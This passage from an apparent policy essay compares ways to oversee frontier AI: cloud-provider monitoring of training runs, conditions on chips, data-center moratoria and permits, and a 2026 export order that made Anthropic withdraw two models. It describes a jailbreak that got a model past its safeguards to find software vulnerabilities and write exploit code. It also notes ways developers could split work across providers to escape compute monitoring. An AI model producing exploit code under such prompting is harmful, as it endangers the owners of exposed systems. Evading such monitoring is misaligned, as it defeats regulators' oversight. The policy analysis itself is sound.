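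The size threshold was also fairly high, at 10^20 operations per second, which is the 8-bit capacity of about 50,000 H100s. A slightly smaller cluster would have been exempt and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 39 days. California passed SB 53 a year later without the cluster duties.

### Cloud companies as witnesses and enforcers

Heim and colleagues developed the same idea in more detail in 2024. They proposed that cloud companies protect their customers' models from theft, keep records of large users, verify what those users are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks have similar duties to identify customers and stop illegal payments.

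Keeping records would be the easiest part, because cloud companies already track usage for billing. From a customer's chips and hours, they can calculate the most computing it could have done. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, whose 276,000 H100-equivalents could do about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days at 30% of their top speed. SpaceX could tell a regulator that Anthropic had enough computing there for four runs of 10^26 FLOP a month. Billing records alone wouldn't show whether Anthropic had used the chips to train models or to serve customers.

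To find that out, the cloud company would have to look at how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips steadily busy, exchange data between them in regular patterns, and send little over the internet. In one set of more than 3,000 jobs, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running. The researchers warn that a 5% error rate may be too high. If a cloud company had 1,000 large jobs and 10 were frontier training runs, software that was wrong 5% of the time would correctly flag nine or ten of those runs and falsely flag about 50 other jobs.

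Changes in training since 2024 probably make it harder for a cloud company to recognize a customer's training run. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers, and a run spread over several sites sends more data outside the building. A customer could also divide the work among several cloud companies so that none of them saw a suspicious amount of computing.

Even with perfect detection, a regulator would not know whether a model was safe. Cloud companies cannot check whether a customer ran a particular safety test without seeing the customer's code and data, which customers do not normally allow. Some chips have features that could prove the test was run without revealing the code and data, but Heim and colleagues considered them unproven for this purpose.

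Privacy is a more manageable problem. The rules would cover only a few companies with very large computing bills, and data protection laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. Foreign customers may still object if an American cloud company has to report their work to Washington. The researchers accept that this could cost American companies sales abroad, and want other countries to adopt the same rules.

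A harder objection is that some developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centers, where no outside landlord can report on what they do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, but then the company would be reporting on itself. A government would need its own inspectors or independent auditors at those sites, as it does at a chemical plant.

The United States briefly began to build part of this system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later. The duties would not have covered American customers such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

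### Chips in exchange for oversight

A government could also attach conditions to the chips, as in the 2025 proposal modeled on nuclear treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI version would offer chips in return for safety tests and reports on large training runs.

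This has an advantage over closing a site, because a developer cannot escape it by building elsewhere. A developer that refused would also be at a greater disadvantage each year, as other developers' sites outgrew its own.

But the developer would keep the chips it already had, and several developers have many times the chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run. So conditions on new chips could keep a developer from staying at the frontier for long, while doing little to stop it from training one dangerous model this year. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once and restore service later, so cutting off cloud service is a better tool for emergencies.

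The United States would also need a new law to apply such conditions at home, where developers need no export license. And the offer would be worth less to any country that could get comparable chips from China.

### A moratorium that only Congress could lift

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) would halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress enacted certain protections. These would have to prevent companies from releasing harmful AI products, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, and keep data centers from raising electricity bills or damaging the environment. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar laws, which would make it harder to avoid the pause by building abroad.

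The conditions apply to Congress rather than to the companies, so a developer could not get its data center approved by testing its models well. The pause would continue for everyone until the laws passed. By the Carnegie estimates, each year of delay would cost about $5.5 billion for every gigawatt waiting to open. The industry would therefore have a strong reason to support a safety law it could accept, and an equally strong reason to lobby for repeal of the moratorium. A later Congress could repeal it without enacting any protections.

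A pause on construction would also leave existing data centers running. Frontier developers could keep training on them, although computing would become scarcer and more expensive.

A state could instead make each permit depend on the safety of the models trained at the site. Building inspectors can't assess a model, so the permit office could ask an AI regulator about the developer. British councils similarly ask the national safety regulator for advice before they allow new homes near a hazardous plant.

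Timing is a bigger problem. A state issues the permit before construction, often two years or more before the first training run, and the site may then serve several tenants and dozens of models. A single approval would soon be out of date, so the permit would need a continuing condition, such as a ban on training models above a certain size there without a current safety certificate. The operator would then have to check its tenants' certificates and training runs, which raises the same difficulties as Heim and colleagues' proposal.

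### The Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026

In June 2026, the American government did force a developer to withdraw two models, and it used no site at all.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations doing defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable that got around some of its safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

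*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

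On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for certain exports, and they take effect at once, without public comment. Commerce had often used them to block chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

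The letter covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, violations carried criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

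| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign access, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| June 18 | Four members of the House, from both parties, ask Commerce for its evidence and legal basis |
| June 23 | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government over the order |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
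| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

To get the models back, Anthropic trained an additional filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff and computing to help test them, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued earlier cooperation.

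The June 30 letter cited Anthropic's commitments as the reason for lifting the controls, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Was using the model an export?

The legal basis for the letter was weak in places. One regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the House members asked what evidence Commerce had of such a military use and whether it had skipped the public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

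A bigger question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. When a customer in London gets an answer from the model, the weights stay on the company's servers. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a chatbot's answers don't release it, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

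The government could reply that access can transfer some of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. It could also reply that some answers might be controlled information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein finds the second argument plausible for particular answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to claim that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

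Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic switched off the models within hours, though it disagreed with the order and questioned the process. An order of doubtful legality can evidently be effective when disobeying it risks prosecution and a court challenge could take months.

### Site, chips, staff or company?

The location of the computing hardly mattered. The letter named no data center, and officials did not need to enter one. Running the models in Canada would probably not have helped Anthropic, because the letter also covered transfers within and between foreign countries, and Anthropic would still have been an American company.

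Chips mattered little too. There is no public sign that Commerce threatened Anthropic's supply.

The rule on foreign staff made the order more burdensome. As Rozenshtein points out, it could have barred some of the researchers best able to fix the problem from using the model, and over time it would make foreign talent harder to recruit. Commerce dropped this restriction for Mythos 5 on June 26, before it allowed general access to either model. Even a company with only American staff, though, would have had to cut off its foreign customers under the order.

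The American order worked because Anthropic is an American company, with its executives and most of its business within reach of American courts. The government could not have done the same to a Chinese developer. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone could download, and marketed it by promising access without borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai had presumably planned the release earlier, but the American order could not have stopped it.

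The order had such a wide effect because Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality. If it had been able to, it could have kept selling to Americans and lost only its foreign sales. A developer that expects a similar order could start checking its users' nationality now, so that it would lose fewer sales.

Moving its head office abroad would be a slow and uncertain way for a developer to avoid American authority. American export rules can still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, so a model trained in Indiana might still be covered after its developer moved to Zurich. The developer would probably have to train a new model abroad, and it might still need American chips to do so.

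The episode is the best available evidence that a government can get safety commitments from a frontier developer by threatening its access to customers. After less than three weeks of lost access, Anthropic made promises about testing that none of the published chip agreements with the Gulf states contain. But the case was unusual because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It also supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe models, so it had less reason to resist than some competitors would.

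Export law also has limits as a safety tool. The order controlled who could use the two models, but it did not stop Anthropic from training the next one or letting its American staff use them. Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie study, told Gizmodo that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products". They are also poorly suited to dangers from American users, or from the model itself while it is still inside the company.

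Repeated orders could weaken the government's leverage by driving customers away. An industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Foreign cybersecurity teams lost access in June along with everyone else (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

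The government has since moved toward regular reviews of new models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for such reviews, but the administration had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Until developers see the criteria, they can't check whether they comply. The Center for American Progress calls this arrangement licensing that is voluntary "in name only".

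### Powers over a plant and powers over a model

Under Seveso III, the authority that reads a chemical plant's safety report can also inspect the plant and close it. AI regulators have some of the same powers, but different officials hold them for different purposes. The European Commission comes closest to having them all. It can examine a model and have it withdrawn from the EU market, but it could not stop the developer from training or using the same model in Texas.

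| Power | Chemical plant under Seveso III | Data center permits | AI safety laws | US export law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require notice in advance | Yes, before construction or operation | Yes, for the building | EU: yes, once the developer knows a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Yes, if Commerce requires a license |
| Reject a safety document | Yes | Only on matters such as pollution and power | EU: can demand changes. California: no | No public standard for models |
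| Inspect | Yes, the plant | Yes, the building and its equipment | EU: can evaluate the model. California: no routine inspections | Tests of models by agreement |
| Stop operation before an accident | Yes | Yes, for permit violations | EU: can have a model withdrawn from its market. California: no | Can block foreign access |
| Stop development of a new product | Yes, at that plant | Only by stopping work at that site | No general power | No clear power over training inside the US |
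| Keep authority if the head office moves | Yes | Yes | Usually, if the developer keeps its customers | Probably, for American technology |
| Control copies elsewhere | Not applicable | No | EU: only on its market | Only if the holder obeys American law |
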